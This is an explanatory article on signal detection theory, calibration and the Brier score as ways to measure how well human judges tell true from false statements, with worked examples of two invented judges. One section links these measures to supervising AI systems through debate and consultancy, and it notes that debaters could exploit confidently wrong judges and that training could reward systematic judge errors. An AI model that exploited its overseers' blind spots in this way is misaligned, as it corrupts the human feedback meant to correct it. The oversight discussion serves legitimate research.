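# Measuring how well human judges tell truth from deception: d', meta-d' and confidence calibration

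## What a judge of true and false statements does, and why percent correct misleads

Signal detection theory is a method for measuring how well someone tells two kinds of thing apart when the evidence is noisy. Statisticians and psychologists worked out its modern form in the early 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to faint sounds, memory for faces, medical tests and eyewitness identification. It also applies to judging whether a statement is true or false. Its measures separate a judge's ability from any tendency to favor one answer, and later extensions deal with the judge's confidence. Psychologists already use these measures to study lie detection. The measures also matter to people who hope that human judges can check the claims of AI systems that know more than the judges do.

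In the basic experiment, a judge decides whether each of a set of statements is true or false, then says how confident he or she is in that verdict. The researcher knows which statements are true, but the judge does not. In lie-detection studies the statement is often a video of someone who is either lying or honest, but it can also be a claim about the world. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), judges chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. For one item, they had to decide whether American policy in the 1970s held back an existing market for supersonic aircraft or dealt only with exploratory research.

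The researcher must know the answers, but people most want a judge's help with questions whose answers nobody knows. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, accepted this restriction and proposed starting with questions that the experimenter can answer but the judge cannot. They added that the false answer has to be plausible, or the judge will succeed for uninteresting reasons. They also said that the judge needs something to check, because nobody can usefully judge an argument about a coin toss that only the arguers saw.

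### Four outcomes and two judges

A judge's verdict has four possible outcomes. Calling a true statement true is a hit, and calling it false is a miss. Calling a false statement true is a false alarm, and calling it false is a correct rejection.

Many papers on deception use the opposite convention, in which the lie is the thing to detect and a hit is a lie that the judge calls a lie. The choice only changes which numbers appear under which name, but a reader comparing papers has to check which convention each one uses. From here on, a hit is always a true statement judged true.

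Take two invented judges, A and B. Each of them sees the same 100 statements, 50 true and 50 false.

| | Judge A answers "true" | Judge A answers "false" | Judge B answers "true" | Judge B answers "false" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 true statements | 35 hits | 15 misses | 48 hits | 2 misses |
| 50 false statements | 15 false alarms | 35 correct rejections | 28 false alarms | 22 correct rejections |

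Each row adds up to 50 for each judge, so two numbers are enough to rebuild a judge's record. The usual pair is the hit rate (hits divided by the number of true statements) and the false-alarm rate (false alarms divided by the number of false statements). Judge A has a hit rate of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.30, while Judge B has rates of 0.96 and 0.56. If calling a false statement false counted as a hit instead, the same answers would give B a hit rate of 0.44 and a false-alarm rate of 0.04.

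Both judges are right 70 times out of 100, but they make different errors. A accepts 15 of the 50 false statements and rejects 15 of the 50 true ones, while B accepts 28 false statements and rejects only 2 true ones. An editor who wanted to keep false claims out of print would do far better with A, who stops 35 of them to B's 22. B would suit an editor whose main concern was to avoid rejecting true stories.

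The verdicts also differ in reliability. When A answers "false", A is right 35 times out of 50, or 70%, and A's "true" is equally reliable. B answers "false" only 24 times but is right in 22 of them, or 92%. B's "true" is right 48 times out of 76, or 63%. B's "false" is therefore the most reliable verdict either judge gives, although both judges are 70% correct overall.

### What happens when the mix of statements changes

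The base rate is the share of statements that are true. In the example, the experimenter set it at 50%. Suppose instead that only 10 of every 100 statements are true, and that both judges accept true and false statements at the same rates as before. A accepts 7 of the 10 true statements and rejects 63 of the 90 false ones, so A is still right 70% of the time. B accepts an average of 9.6 of the 10 true statements but rejects only 39.6 of the 90 false ones, so B is right 49.2% of the time, slightly less often than if B had flipped a coin.

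The general rule is a weighted average:

percent correct = (share of true statements × hit rate) + (share of false statements × correct-rejection rate)

Hee Sun Park and the deception researcher Timothy Levine published this rule in 2001 as a model of lie-detection experiments. Levine explains that most people tend to believe what they hear, so they judge honest messages more accurately than lies, and their overall accuracy rises in a straight line as the share of honest messages grows. The slope is the hit rate minus the correct-rejection rate. For A that is 0.70 − 0.70, or zero, so the base rate doesn't affect A's score. For B it is 0.96 − 0.44, or 0.52, so each ten-point increase in the percentage of true statements adds about five points to B's score.

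| Share of statements that are true | Judge A | Judge B | Someone who always answers "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 49% | 10% |
| 50% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 90% | 70% | 91% | 90% |

The last column shows that when nine statements in ten are true, someone who answers "true" without listening scores 20 points higher than A and within a point of B.

This arithmetic assumes that the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same when the mix changes, but they may not. A judge who noticed that nearly everything was false might well become stricter, and then B would not fall as far as 49%. The evidence suggests that judges do not adjust enough to remove the effect. In *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*, Levine, Clare and colleagues varied the share of honest messages in three experiments with 120, 205 and 243 participants. Accuracy rose linearly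 with that share in all three, with an average effect of r = 0.61, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

Most lie-detection experiments use equal numbers of true and false statements, a base rate that *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) describes as "ubiquitous". This makes studies comparable, but it also means that a published percentage, such as the average of about 54%, describes accuracy when half the statements are lies. Anyone who wants to estimate accuracy for a different proportion of lies needs the hit rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

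Bond and DePaulo (2006) reported in *Accuracy of deception judgments* that other indexes of discrimination correlate highly with percent correct. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 2,349 respondents and 32,776 judgments, found a nearly perfect correlation between percent correct and signal-detection sensitivity. Percent correct is therefore mostly sufficient for ranking judges within studies like these. But as Judges A and B show, it can fail when two judges differ greatly in how much they lean toward answering "true" or "false", or when someone applies a score from one mix of statements to another.

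Averaging the percent correct for true statements with the percent correct for false statements removes the effect of the base rate. The average is (70 + 70)/2 for A and (96 + 44)/2 for B, so both judges get 70% again, now for any mix. But treating them as equally able on this basis assumes that a judge who becomes stricter loses one percentage point of hits for each percentage point of false alarms avoided. The table alone can't show whether B, if as strict as A, would have the same counts as A or better ones. That requires a model of what happens between hearing a statement and giving a verdict. The measure d', the distance between a judge's internal evidence for true and for false statements, is based on a model of this kind.

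### Three questions about a judge

Most people who ask for a percentage want to know whether the judge can tell true statements from false ones at all. Someone who always answers "true" cannot, whatever the score, so a good measure of ability should give that person zero at every base rate.

Truth bias is the tendency to answer "true" more often than "false" whatever the evidence. Counting a judge's "true" answers is a poor way to measure it, because the count also depends on the base rate. When 50 of 100 statements are true, A answers "true" 50 times and B answers "true" 76 times, so B looks biased and A does not. With 10 true statements, A would answer "true" 34 times and look credulous. With 90, A would answer "true" 66 times and look suspicious, although A's way of judging each kind of statement has not changed. B would answer "true" 92 times at 90 true statements and look almost neutral.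 The choice of bias measure therefore matters. In *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, the raw and signal-detection estimates of bias differed, even though the two measures of ability agreed.

The last question is whether the judge's confidence follows the judge's accuracy. There are two things to want here, and a judge can have one without the other. Imagine someone who is right 70 times in 100 and who reports 70% confidence every single time. The stated confidence matches the rate of being right, which is what researchers mean by calibration. Yet the ratings are useless for finding the 30 mistakes, because every verdict carries the same number. Another judge might say 99% on the right verdicts and 90% on the wrong ones. That judge is badly overconfident, but anyone who knew the pattern could pick out every error. (A scale on which 0 means "not at all confident" and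 100 means "extremely confident" adds a complication of its own, since a rating of 60 on it need not mean a 60% chance of being right.)

Many deception researchers long held that confidence does not help to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. *Confidence Can Be Used to Discriminate Between Accurate and Inaccurate Lie Decisions* disputes this on theoretical grounds. It argues that the old view made sense as long as people seemed unable to tell liars from truth-tellers. If they sometimes can, signal detection theory gives a reason to expect their confidence to be somewhat informative too. How informative it is has to be measured, which is harder than it looks.

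### Debate, consultancy and the supervision of AI systems

Debate and consultancy are procedures for getting a sound verdict from a judge who knows less than the people or machines giving the advice. In a debate, two advisers, human or AI, argue for opposite answers, and the judge reads the exchange and decides who is right. Irving and two colleagues proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. In an example from Irving and Askell, two systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and objects to the other's choice, Bali, because the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. The other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be wrong, and the judge asks questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy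 as a comparison for debate. The quality of the judge matters because developers use human verdicts to train AI systems. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), warns of systematic human error in that training signal, because if judges reliably prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, training will favour it. The danger grows as the systems come to know more than their judges, and *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists the limits of human expertise as one of five bottlenecks in supervision. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, but it has to assume that human input rewards correct answers reliably enough.

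Whether people meet that standard is an open question. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. It would improve the answers of judges who can follow arguments they could not have invented, and worsen the answers of judges who accept whatever flatters their prejudices. They called the threshold an intuition and warned that it could differ widely between questions. Even so, it gives a reason to measure judges individually, since the average across judges could be above the threshold while many of them were below it. Confidence also matters. Michael and colleagues argue that debate could remain useful even if it cannot settle some questions, provided that judges avoid being confidently wrong in ways a debater could exploit.

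In consultancy, the base rate is the share of cases in which the adviser argues for the right answer. Experimenters commonly set it at one half. A judge who believed every adviser would then score 50%, but would score 90% if advisers argued for the right answer nine times in ten. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably an easy baseline for debate to beat, because the consultant has an even chance of defending the wrong answer. In a debate, one of the two answers is always correct, so a general tendency to believe people favours neither side. A judge can still favour whoever speaks first or last, so Carro and colleagues prepared their debates in both orders.

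## 1954 to 1966: d' and the decision criterion

The model behind d' came out of work on radar and sonar. Operators had to decide whether a faint trace on a cluttered screen was an enemy submarine or nothing, and by the late 1940s engineers were sorting such decisions into hits, misses and false alarms. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) generalized this problem in *The theory of signal detectability*. An observer receives a varying voltage for a fixed time and must decide whether it is noise alone or a signal mixed with noise. The best possible receiver computes a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that voltage with a signal present divided by its probability with noise alone.

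Peterson and Birdsall belonged to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where, according to Acoustics Today (2021), their colleague Wilson "Spike" Tanner applied the mathematics to human perception. In *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, Tanner and Swets (1954) analysed how people detect a light signal against a uniform background, and treated the observer as making a decision from uncertain evidence. John Swets and David Green developed the theory over the next decade, and their 1966 book, *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*, became its classic text. Part of the theory dates back to 1860, when Gustav Fechner used random error in the nervous system to explain why people sometimes judge the lighter of two weights to be heavier. Link (1994), in *Rediscovering the Past*, argues that Fechner never got the credit he deserved, and counts response bias among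 the later additions.

Signal detection theory displaced the belief in a fixed sensory threshold. On the older view, a person detects any stimulus that crosses a limit set by the senses, and a "yes" to anything weaker is a guess. This view made some results hard to interpret, such as the higher thresholds experimenters found for swear words than for neutral words. One somewhat Freudian explanation was that the mind protects itself from unpleasant material. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives another explanation, that people want to be surer before they report a swear word because a wrong report is embarrassing and nobody expects to meet one in a laboratory. A threshold alone can't separate the two explanations, because it depends both on how well people see the words and on how willing they are to report them.

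### Two distributions and a criterion

Suppose that each statement gives the judge an impression of how true it seems, and that a single number, x, can represent this impression, with higher values for statements that seem more true. The impression is noisy because some liars tell a good story, some honest people stumble over theirs, and the judge's attention wanders. True and false statements therefore each produce a range of values. If the judge has any ability to tell them apart, the values for true statements are higher on average, but the two ranges overlap.

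The standard model also assumes that both ranges follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with the same standard deviation. Since x has no natural unit, the standard deviation can serve as the unit. d' is the distance between the two averages in these units. If zero lies halfway between the two averages, true statements average +d'/2 and false statements average −d'/2.

In the model, the judge reaches a verdict by comparing x with a criterion, c, and answers "true" when x is greater than c and "false" otherwise. Unlike a threshold, the criterion is under the judge's control. When c = 0, the criterion is at the midpoint. A negative c makes the judge more likely to answer "true", and a positive c makes that answer less likely.

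The hit rate H is the part of the true-statement distribution that lies above c, and the false-alarm rate F is the part of the false-statement distribution that lies above the same point. Let Φ(y) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below y. Then:

H = Φ(d'/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

The function z reverses Φ: it takes a proportion and returns the corresponding point on the scale, so z(0.50) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Applying z to both lines gives z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second from the first eliminates c, and adding them eliminates d':

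d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5[z(H) + z(F)]

Judge A's hit and false-alarm rates of 0.70 and 0.30 have z values of 0.524 and −0.524, so A's d' is 1.05 and A's c is 0. Judge B's rates of 0.96 and 0.56 have z values of 1.751 and 0.151, so B's d' is 1.60 and B's c is −0.95. Both judges are right 70 times in 100, but on this model B separates true from false statements better than A does and loses accuracy by answering "true" too readily.

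The model also gives the results each judge would get with a different criterion:

| Criterion | A: hit rate | A: false-alarm rate | A: percent correct | B: hit rate | B: false-alarm rate | B: percent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 63% | 0.96 | 0.58 | 69% |
| −0.5 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 68% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 76% |
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 79% |
| +0.5 | 0.51 | 0.15 | 68% | 0.62 | 0.10 | 76% |
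| +1.0 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 63% | 0.42 | 0.04 | 69% |

The percentages are for equal numbers of true and false statements. The editor who preferred A for keeping false claims out of print would do even better to persuade B to be stricter. If B accepted only 30% of false statements, as A does, B would accept 86% of the true ones, compared with 70% for A.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the reverse case, in which percent correct suggests a difference in ability that doesn't exist rather than hiding a real one. In its example of a memory test, one person is right about 84% of the time and another about 74%, yet both have a d' of 2. The second person scores lower because they strongly favour one answer.

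*A tutorial for deception detection analysis* (Vuorre and Zloteanu, 2023) uses the opposite convention for hits, which doesn't change d'. B's hit and false-alarm rates become 0.44 and 0.04, and d' is still 1.60. But B's c becomes +0.95, because it now measures B's reluctance to answer "lie". Readers therefore need to know which answer counts as "yes" to interpret the sign of c.

All this depends on the criterion moving independently of d', and a good deal of evidence shows that it does. Ashby and Wenger (2023), in *Statistical Decision Theory*, report that in thousands of applications a stronger signal has mostly changed d', while new rewards and penalties have mostly changed the criterion. Stanislaw and Todorov cite a case closer to judging statements, in which the definition of reasonable doubt in a jury's instructions affected how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told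 guilty defendants from innocent ones.

### The ROC curve

A single pair of rates can't test the model, because the model has two parameters, d' and c, and some combination of them will fit any pair perfectly. A test requires several pairs of rates from the same judge at different criteria. An experimenter can get them by changing the payoffs or the instructions, for instance by asking the judge in one session to answer "true" only when sure. Collecting confidence ratings takes less work, because each level of the rating scale can be treated as a separate criterion.

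The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, a term from radar, plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible criterion. It starts at the bottom left, where the judge never answers "true", and ends at the top right, where the judge always does. When d' is 0, the curve is the diagonal, because the judge accepts true and false statements equally often. A larger d' bends the curve further towards the top left corner. In the table above, A's columns are five points on one curve, and B's are five points on a higher one.

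The fixed-threshold theory implies a straight line instead. If a judge recognises a share p of the true statements for certain and guesses "true" on a share g of all the rest, the false-alarm rate is g and the hit rate is p + (1 − p)g, which rises in a straight line with the false-alarm rate. Tanner (1961) noted in *Implications of Psychophysical Data* that the general model could be made to specify the data that must appear if a threshold exists, so experiments could settle the dispute. Ashby and Wenger report that measured curves do bend, as the normal model requires, and Maniscalco and Lau (2014) say in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* that the model's curves match the measured ones well across a range of tasks. Some memory researchers still defend thresholds, however, and a person weighing up an argument may not behave like one listening for a faint tone.

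The comparison between A and B depends heavily on the choice of theory. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate gives 0.40 for both. The threshold theory's own measure, p = (H − F)/(1 − F), is much higher for B (0.91) than for A (0.57). The difference in d' falls between these two results. Every way of scoring a single pair of rates assumes some theory. Percent correct, for example, assumes that hits and false alarms trade one for one, which would make the ROC curve a straight line parallel to the diagonal.

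The area under the curve summarizes a judge's ability in one number that does not depend on where the criterion is. It is 0.5 for someone who can't tell true from false and 1 for someone who always can. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement makes a stronger impression on the judge than a randomly chosen false one.

This is because, when the criterion is exactly where the false statement's impression falls, the hit rate is the probability that the true statement's impression lands above it. Averaging this hit rate over all the places where the false statement's impression might fall gives the overall probability that the true statement's impression is the higher of the two. The same averaging, done along the horizontal axis of the plot, gives the area under the curve. The proof does not assume normal distributions, so the result holds for distributions of any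 shape. For normal distributions with equal variance, the area is Φ(d'/√2), which is 0.77 for A and 0.87 for B.

### The best criterion

Where should a judge put the criterion? That depends on how common true statements are and on what each kind of mistake costs. For any impression x, the relevant quantity is again the likelihood ratio, here the height of the true-statement curve at x divided by the height of the false-statement curve. With the two normal curves of the standard model, it simplifies to

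L(x) = exp(−(x − d'/2)²/2) / exp(−(x + d'/2)²/2) = exp(d'x)

The judge should answer "true" when this ratio is large enough to outweigh the initial odds against truth and the cost of being wrong. The required value is

β = [P(false) × (cost of a false alarm + benefit of a correct rejection)] / [P(true) × (cost of a miss + benefit of a hit)]

with every cost and benefit entered as a positive number. The rule is to answer "true" when exp(d'x) is greater than β. Taking logarithms and dividing by d' turns this into a criterion on the judge's own scale:

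c* = ln(β)/d'

If true and false statements are equally common and both errors are equally bad, β is 1 and the best criterion is 0, where A's already is. If only 10% of statements are true and both errors are still equally bad, β is 9 and ln(β) is 2.20, so the best criterion is 2.10 for A and 1.37 for B. The weaker judge has to move further because a given change in a weak judge's impression is weaker evidence.

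At a criterion of 2.10, A accepts about 6% of true statements and fewer than 1 in 200 false ones, and so would answer "true" about once in 100 statements. A would be right 90.2% of the time, compared with 70% at a criterion of 0, but a judge who rejected every statement would be right 90% of the time. B would answer "true" about four times in 100 and be right 91.5% of the time. When true statements are rare, a weak judge is right most often by almost never answering "true". For a judge with a d' of 0.5, the best criterion is 4.4, at which the judge would answer "true" about once in 300,000 statements.

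That advice depends on how bad each kind of error is assumed to be. If missing a true statement were nine times as bad as accepting a false one, this would offset the odds, β would return to 1 and A's best criterion would again be 0. Unequal errors can also raise the criterion. If half the statements are true and printing a false claim is five times as bad as losing a true story, A's best criterion is 1.53, at which A accepts 16% of true statements and 2% of false ones.

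The formula can also be used in reverse, to find when a judge's existing criterion would be optimal. B's c of −0.95 and d' of 1.60 imply a β of 0.22, so B answers "true" unless the evidence favours falsehood by more than about 4.6 to 1. If the two kinds of error are equally serious, this criterion would be optimal when 82% of statements are true. B's truth bias is therefore a mistake in an experiment where half the statements are lies, but it could serve B well among mostly honest people.

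Levine and colleagues' base-rate experiments suggest that people don't necessarily find the best criterion. Ashby and Wenger point out that people have to learn it, and should be expected to use worse ones until they do.

A deeper objection is that people may not use a criterion in this way at all. According to the model, a biased judge will sometimes answer "true" even when the evidence slightly favours "false". But experiments Balakrishnan published in 1999 suggest that even biased observers choose whichever answer the evidence favours. Ashby and Wenger prefer to explain bias with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person keeps sampling evidence and adding it up until the total reaches an upper or a lower limit. Bias then comes from setting one limit closer than the other. A judge with a truth bias would weigh each piece of evidence fairly, but would need less total evidence to answer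 "true" than to answer "false". The value of c still describes how far such a judge leans towards "true", but it no longer describes how the bias arises.

### One statement or two

In the yes/no task described so far, the judge sees one statement at a time and accepts or rejects it. In a two-alternative task, such as a debate, the judge sees a true statement and a false one together and picks the one that seems more true.

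The same d' produces different percentages of correct judgments in the two tasks. In the yes/no task, an unbiased judge's criterion is d'/2 from each average, so the judge is right with probability Φ(d'/2). In the two-alternative task, the judge is right when the true statement's impression exceeds the false one's. If the two impressions vary independently, their difference has an average of d' and a standard deviation of √2, because the variances add. The judge is then right with probability Φ(d'/√2), which is also the area under the ROC curve.

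| d' | Yes/no task, unbiased judge | Two-alternative task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.05 (Judge A) | 70% | 77% |
| 1.60 (Judge B) | 79% | 87% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% |

A score of 76% from a debate and a score of 69% from single statements can thus reflect the same ability. If p is the proportion correct, d' is 2z(p) for an unbiased judge in the yes/no task and √2 × z(p) in the two-alternative task. Applying the yes/no formula to the debate score would give a d' of 1.41 instead of the correct value of 1.

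The advantage depends on having two independent impressions, which judges of a debate may not have. If the advisers defend answers that contradict each other, whatever makes one answer look better may make the other look worse by the same amount. In the extreme case, the second impression adds nothing, and the judge is right with probability Φ(d'/2), just as with a single statement. The √2 conversion should therefore be checked before it is applied to debates, ideally by having the same people judge the same claims both singly and in pairs. An ideal observer who gets r independent looks at the same stimulus multiplies d' by √r, but Ashby and Wenger report that human observers gain less than this even in simple detection tasks, probably because they forget some of what they saw.

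A researcher can measure a judge's preference for the first or second statement in a pair by treating "the first one is true" as the "yes" answer. A hit is choosing the first statement when it is true, a false alarm is choosing it when it is false, and d' is [z(H) − z(F)]/√2. If the judge has no preference for either position, this d' equals the one calculated from the proportion correct.

### Perfect scores and small samples

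The formula for d' breaks down if a judge accepts every true statement or rejects every false one, because z(1) is infinite and z(0) is minus infinity. This happens often with short tests, easy statements or very lopsided judges. Researchers commonly use one of two repairs:

- The 1/(2N) correction changes only the extreme rates. With N statements of the relevant kind, a rate of 0 becomes 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 becomes 1 − 1/(2N).
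- The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and adds 1 to the number of true statements and to the number of false ones, before computing either rate.

Stanislaw and Todorov describe the first correction as more common and the second as possibly better. Those who favour the log-linear correction apply it to every judge, whether or not any rate is extreme, so that all scores are treated the same way. It moves scores slightly towards zero, lowering A's d' from 1.05 to 1.03 and B's from 1.60 to 1.51.

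Neither correction adds information about the judge's ability. A judge with a perfect record on 5 true and 5 false statements gets a d' of 2.56 with the 1/(2N) correction and 2.77 with the log-linear one. A judge with a perfect record on 50 of each gets 4.65 and 4.67, respectively. The scores differ mainly because one test was ten times as long. When many judges have perfect scores, the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science advises making the items harder or adding more of them before applying a correction.

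Ordinary scores are uncertain too. If a judge sees n true statements, chance alone gives the observed hit rate a variance of about H(1 − H)/n. The z function then magnifies a small error in H by 1/φ(z(H)), where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point. The same reasoning applies to false alarms, and the two variances add. For n true and m false statements, this gives

standard error of d' ≈ √( H(1 − H)/[n φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F)/[m φ(z(F))²] )

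For A, with 50 statements of each kind, the standard error is 0.26, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.6. A certainly seems able to tell true from false, but it's unclear how well. If A had judged only 10 statements in total, at the same underlying rates, the standard error would be about 0.83 and the interval would run from below zero to above 2.6, though the approximation is rough with so few statements. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of statements, so reducing it to 0.1 for A would take about 700 statements in total.

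B's standard error is 0.37, larger than A's because a hit rate of 0.96 lies in the tail of the normal curve, where a few more or fewer hits change z a lot. The difference in d' is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.45. So even if every assumption of the model holds, 100 statements each are too few to establish that B is the better judge. With the same rates, each would have to judge about 260 statements for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

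The same noise can make some members of a group look skilled. Vuorre and Zloteanu analyse a synthetic copy of published lie-detection data in which 106 people each judged 20 lies and 20 truths. Average d' was 0.007, so as a group they could not tell lies from truths, yet d' ranges from −0.65 to 1.16 among the first six people in the table. The standard deviation across all 106 was about 0.48, and sampling error alone would produce about 0.40, so the highest scorers in such a group would mostly be lucky. Regression models can estimate how much of the spread reflects real differences in skill, but a 40-statement test is still an imprecise measure of any one person.

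### Unequal variances

The standard model's least secure assumption is that true and false statements produce equally variable impressions. This could easily fail if, for instance, honest people all sound rather alike while some liars are easy to detect and others are completely convincing.

When the two distributions have unequal variances, d' changes with the criterion. Suppose false statements have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the judge's scale of apparent truthfulness, while true statements have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A judge who answers "true" above 0 has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false-alarm rate of 0.50, and the usual formula gives a d' of 1.0. If the same judge answers "true" only above 1.5, the rates fall to 0.50 and 0.07, and the formula gives a d' of 1.5, even though the judge's ability hasn't changed.

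This could account for the whole difference between A and B. Their two pairs of rates would lie on a single ROC curve if the evidence for false statements were about 1.8 times as variable as the evidence for true ones. That ratio is large, but their verdicts don't rule it out. A and B would then be equally able judges with different criteria, as their equal scores of 70% first suggested.

To check for unequal variances, a researcher needs several points on the ROC curve and plots them as z(H) against z(F). If both distributions are normal, the points fall on a straight line whose slope is the standard deviation for false statements divided by the standard deviation for true ones. A slope of 1 supports the standard model. For the stricter judge in the example, the slope is 0.67, and for A and B to share a curve, the slope would have to be 1.8. If the slope differs clearly from 1, the researcher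 can use the area under the curve, which is Φ(intercept/√(1 + slope²)), or d_a, a version of d' that divides the distance between the means by the square root of the average of the two variances. The stricter judge's area is 0.80 and d_a is 1.18, and neither depends on the criterion.

If two normal distributions have different variances, the wider one is higher at both ends of the scale. When true statements have the wider distribution, an ideal judge should therefore answer "true" to statements that seem extremely false as well as to those that seem extremely true. A judge who uses a single criterion would have an ROC curve that dips below the diagonal near one end. Ashby and Wenger note that measured curves are often lopsided, as they would be with unequal variances, but don't show this dip. Other pairs of distributions, such as two exponentials, produce lopsided curves without the dip.

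A slope other than 1 can also have a cause unrelated to the evidence. Maniscalco and Lau simulated data from a model with unequal variances and found that a model with equal variances could fit them well if it allowed confidence to be more informative after one answer than after the other. The unequal-variance model could likewise fit data simulated from that equal-variance model. Anyone who builds an ROC curve from confidence ratings may therefore mistake how the judge uses the ratings for a difference between true and false statements. Researchers can avoid relying on ratings by shifting the criterion with payoffs or instructions and computing a pair of rates at each setting, but they then need a full set of statements for every point on the curve.

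## 1950 to 2003: Calibration and the first tests of confidence

Psychologists have asked people how sure they are of their answers since at least 1885, when Peirce and Jastrow used confidence ratings to study perception. In 1911 Henmon concluded that confidence and accuracy are generally correlated, but that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, report that later research largely supports him.

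Weather forecasters and signal detection researchers measured the relationship between confidence and accuracy separately. Forecasters wanted events they predicted with 70% confidence to occur 70% of the time. Signal detection researchers wanted to know whether people are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

Judge A's verdicts can illustrate both. Suppose A marks each of the 100 verdicts as "high" or "low" confidence, with these results:

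| A's verdicts | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements judged true (right) | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| False statements judged false (right) | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| False statements judged true (wrong) | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| True statements judged false (wrong) | 6 | 9 | 15 |
| All | 52 | 48 | 100 |

A is right in 40 of the 52 high-confidence verdicts (77%) and 30 of the 48 low-confidence ones (62.5%). So A's confidence seems to carry a little information, but the difference of about 14 percentage points has a standard error of about 9, so it could be due to chance.

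The forecasters' measures require probabilities rather than labels. Here, "high" means that A gives the verdict a 90% chance of being right, and "low" means 60%. The lowest sensible value is 50%, because a judge who thought a verdict more likely wrong than right would give the opposite verdict.

### The Brier score

Meteorologists had discussed putting numbers on their confidence since at least 1906, but they disagreed about how to score the results. A bad scoring rule tempts forecasters to play the system, because working out which forecast will score well is often easier than working out the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that removes the temptation. For a judge's verdicts, it is

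Brier score = average of (f − o)²

where f is the stated probability that the verdict is right, and o is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. Brier's own version adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome, which doubles the score when there are two outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

The square is what makes honesty the best policy. Suppose a judge believes that a verdict has a probability p of being right, but states f. The score the judge should expect is

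p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The judge's statement affects only the last term, which is smallest when f equals p. A judge who is really 70% sure can expect a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty. If the score were the unsquared distance between f and o, the expected penalty would be 0.42 for saying 70% and still 0.30 for claiming certainty, so forecasters would learn to exaggerate.

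Brier illustrated the score with ten forecasts, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. On his scale the forecaster scored 0.19. Someone who knew only that it would rain three times, and said 30% every time, would have scored 0.42. The Weather Bureau also tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts. The score met some criticism at first, which Brier put down mostly to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how seldom anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

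Judge A's score comes from four kinds of verdict:

| Verdicts | Number | Squared error for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 90% stated | 40 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Wrong, 90% stated | 12 | 0.81 | 9.72 |
| Right, 60% stated | 30 | 0.16 | 4.80 |
| Wrong, 60% stated | 18 | 0.36 | 6.48 |

The total is 21.40, so the average over 100 verdicts is 0.214. Nearly half of the total comes from the 12 errors A made with high confidence. A's ratings separate right verdicts from wrong ones a little, but A would have scored slightly better, 0.210, by giving the same verdicts with 70% confidence every time.

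### Uncertainty, calibration and resolution

To see how informative ratings can produce a worse score, it helps to split the score up. Murphy did this in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973), which divides the Brier score into three terms. Suppose the judge uses several confidence levels. At level k the judge states f_k, gives n_k of the N verdicts, and is right in a proportion a_k of them. If a is the proportion right overall, then

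Brier score = a(1 − a) + Σ(n_k/N)(f_k − a_k)² − Σ(n_k/N)(a_k − a)²

The first term, uncertainty, is the score a judge would get by always stating the overall proportion of correct judgments. The second, calibration (meteorologists call it reliability), measures how far the stated probabilities are from the proportion of correct judgments at each level of stated probability. Lower values are better, so "miscalibration" would be a better name. The subtracted term, resolution, measures how much accuracy differs between those levels.

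The formula follows from splitting a variance twice. Within one level, the average squared error is the squared gap between f_k and a_k plus the variance of the outcomes at that level, a_k(1 − a_k). Averaged over the levels, those variances equal the overall variance, a(1 − a), minus the variance between levels, which is the resolution.

For A, the uncertainty is 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.210. The calibration term is 0.52 × (0.90 − 0.769)² + 0.48 × (0.60 − 0.625)² = 0.009. The resolution is 0.52 × (0.769 − 0.70)² + 0.48 × (0.625 − 0.70)² = 0.005. So

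0.214 = 0.210 + 0.009 − 0.005

A loses more by stating the wrong numbers than A gains by giving different numbers to better and worse verdicts.

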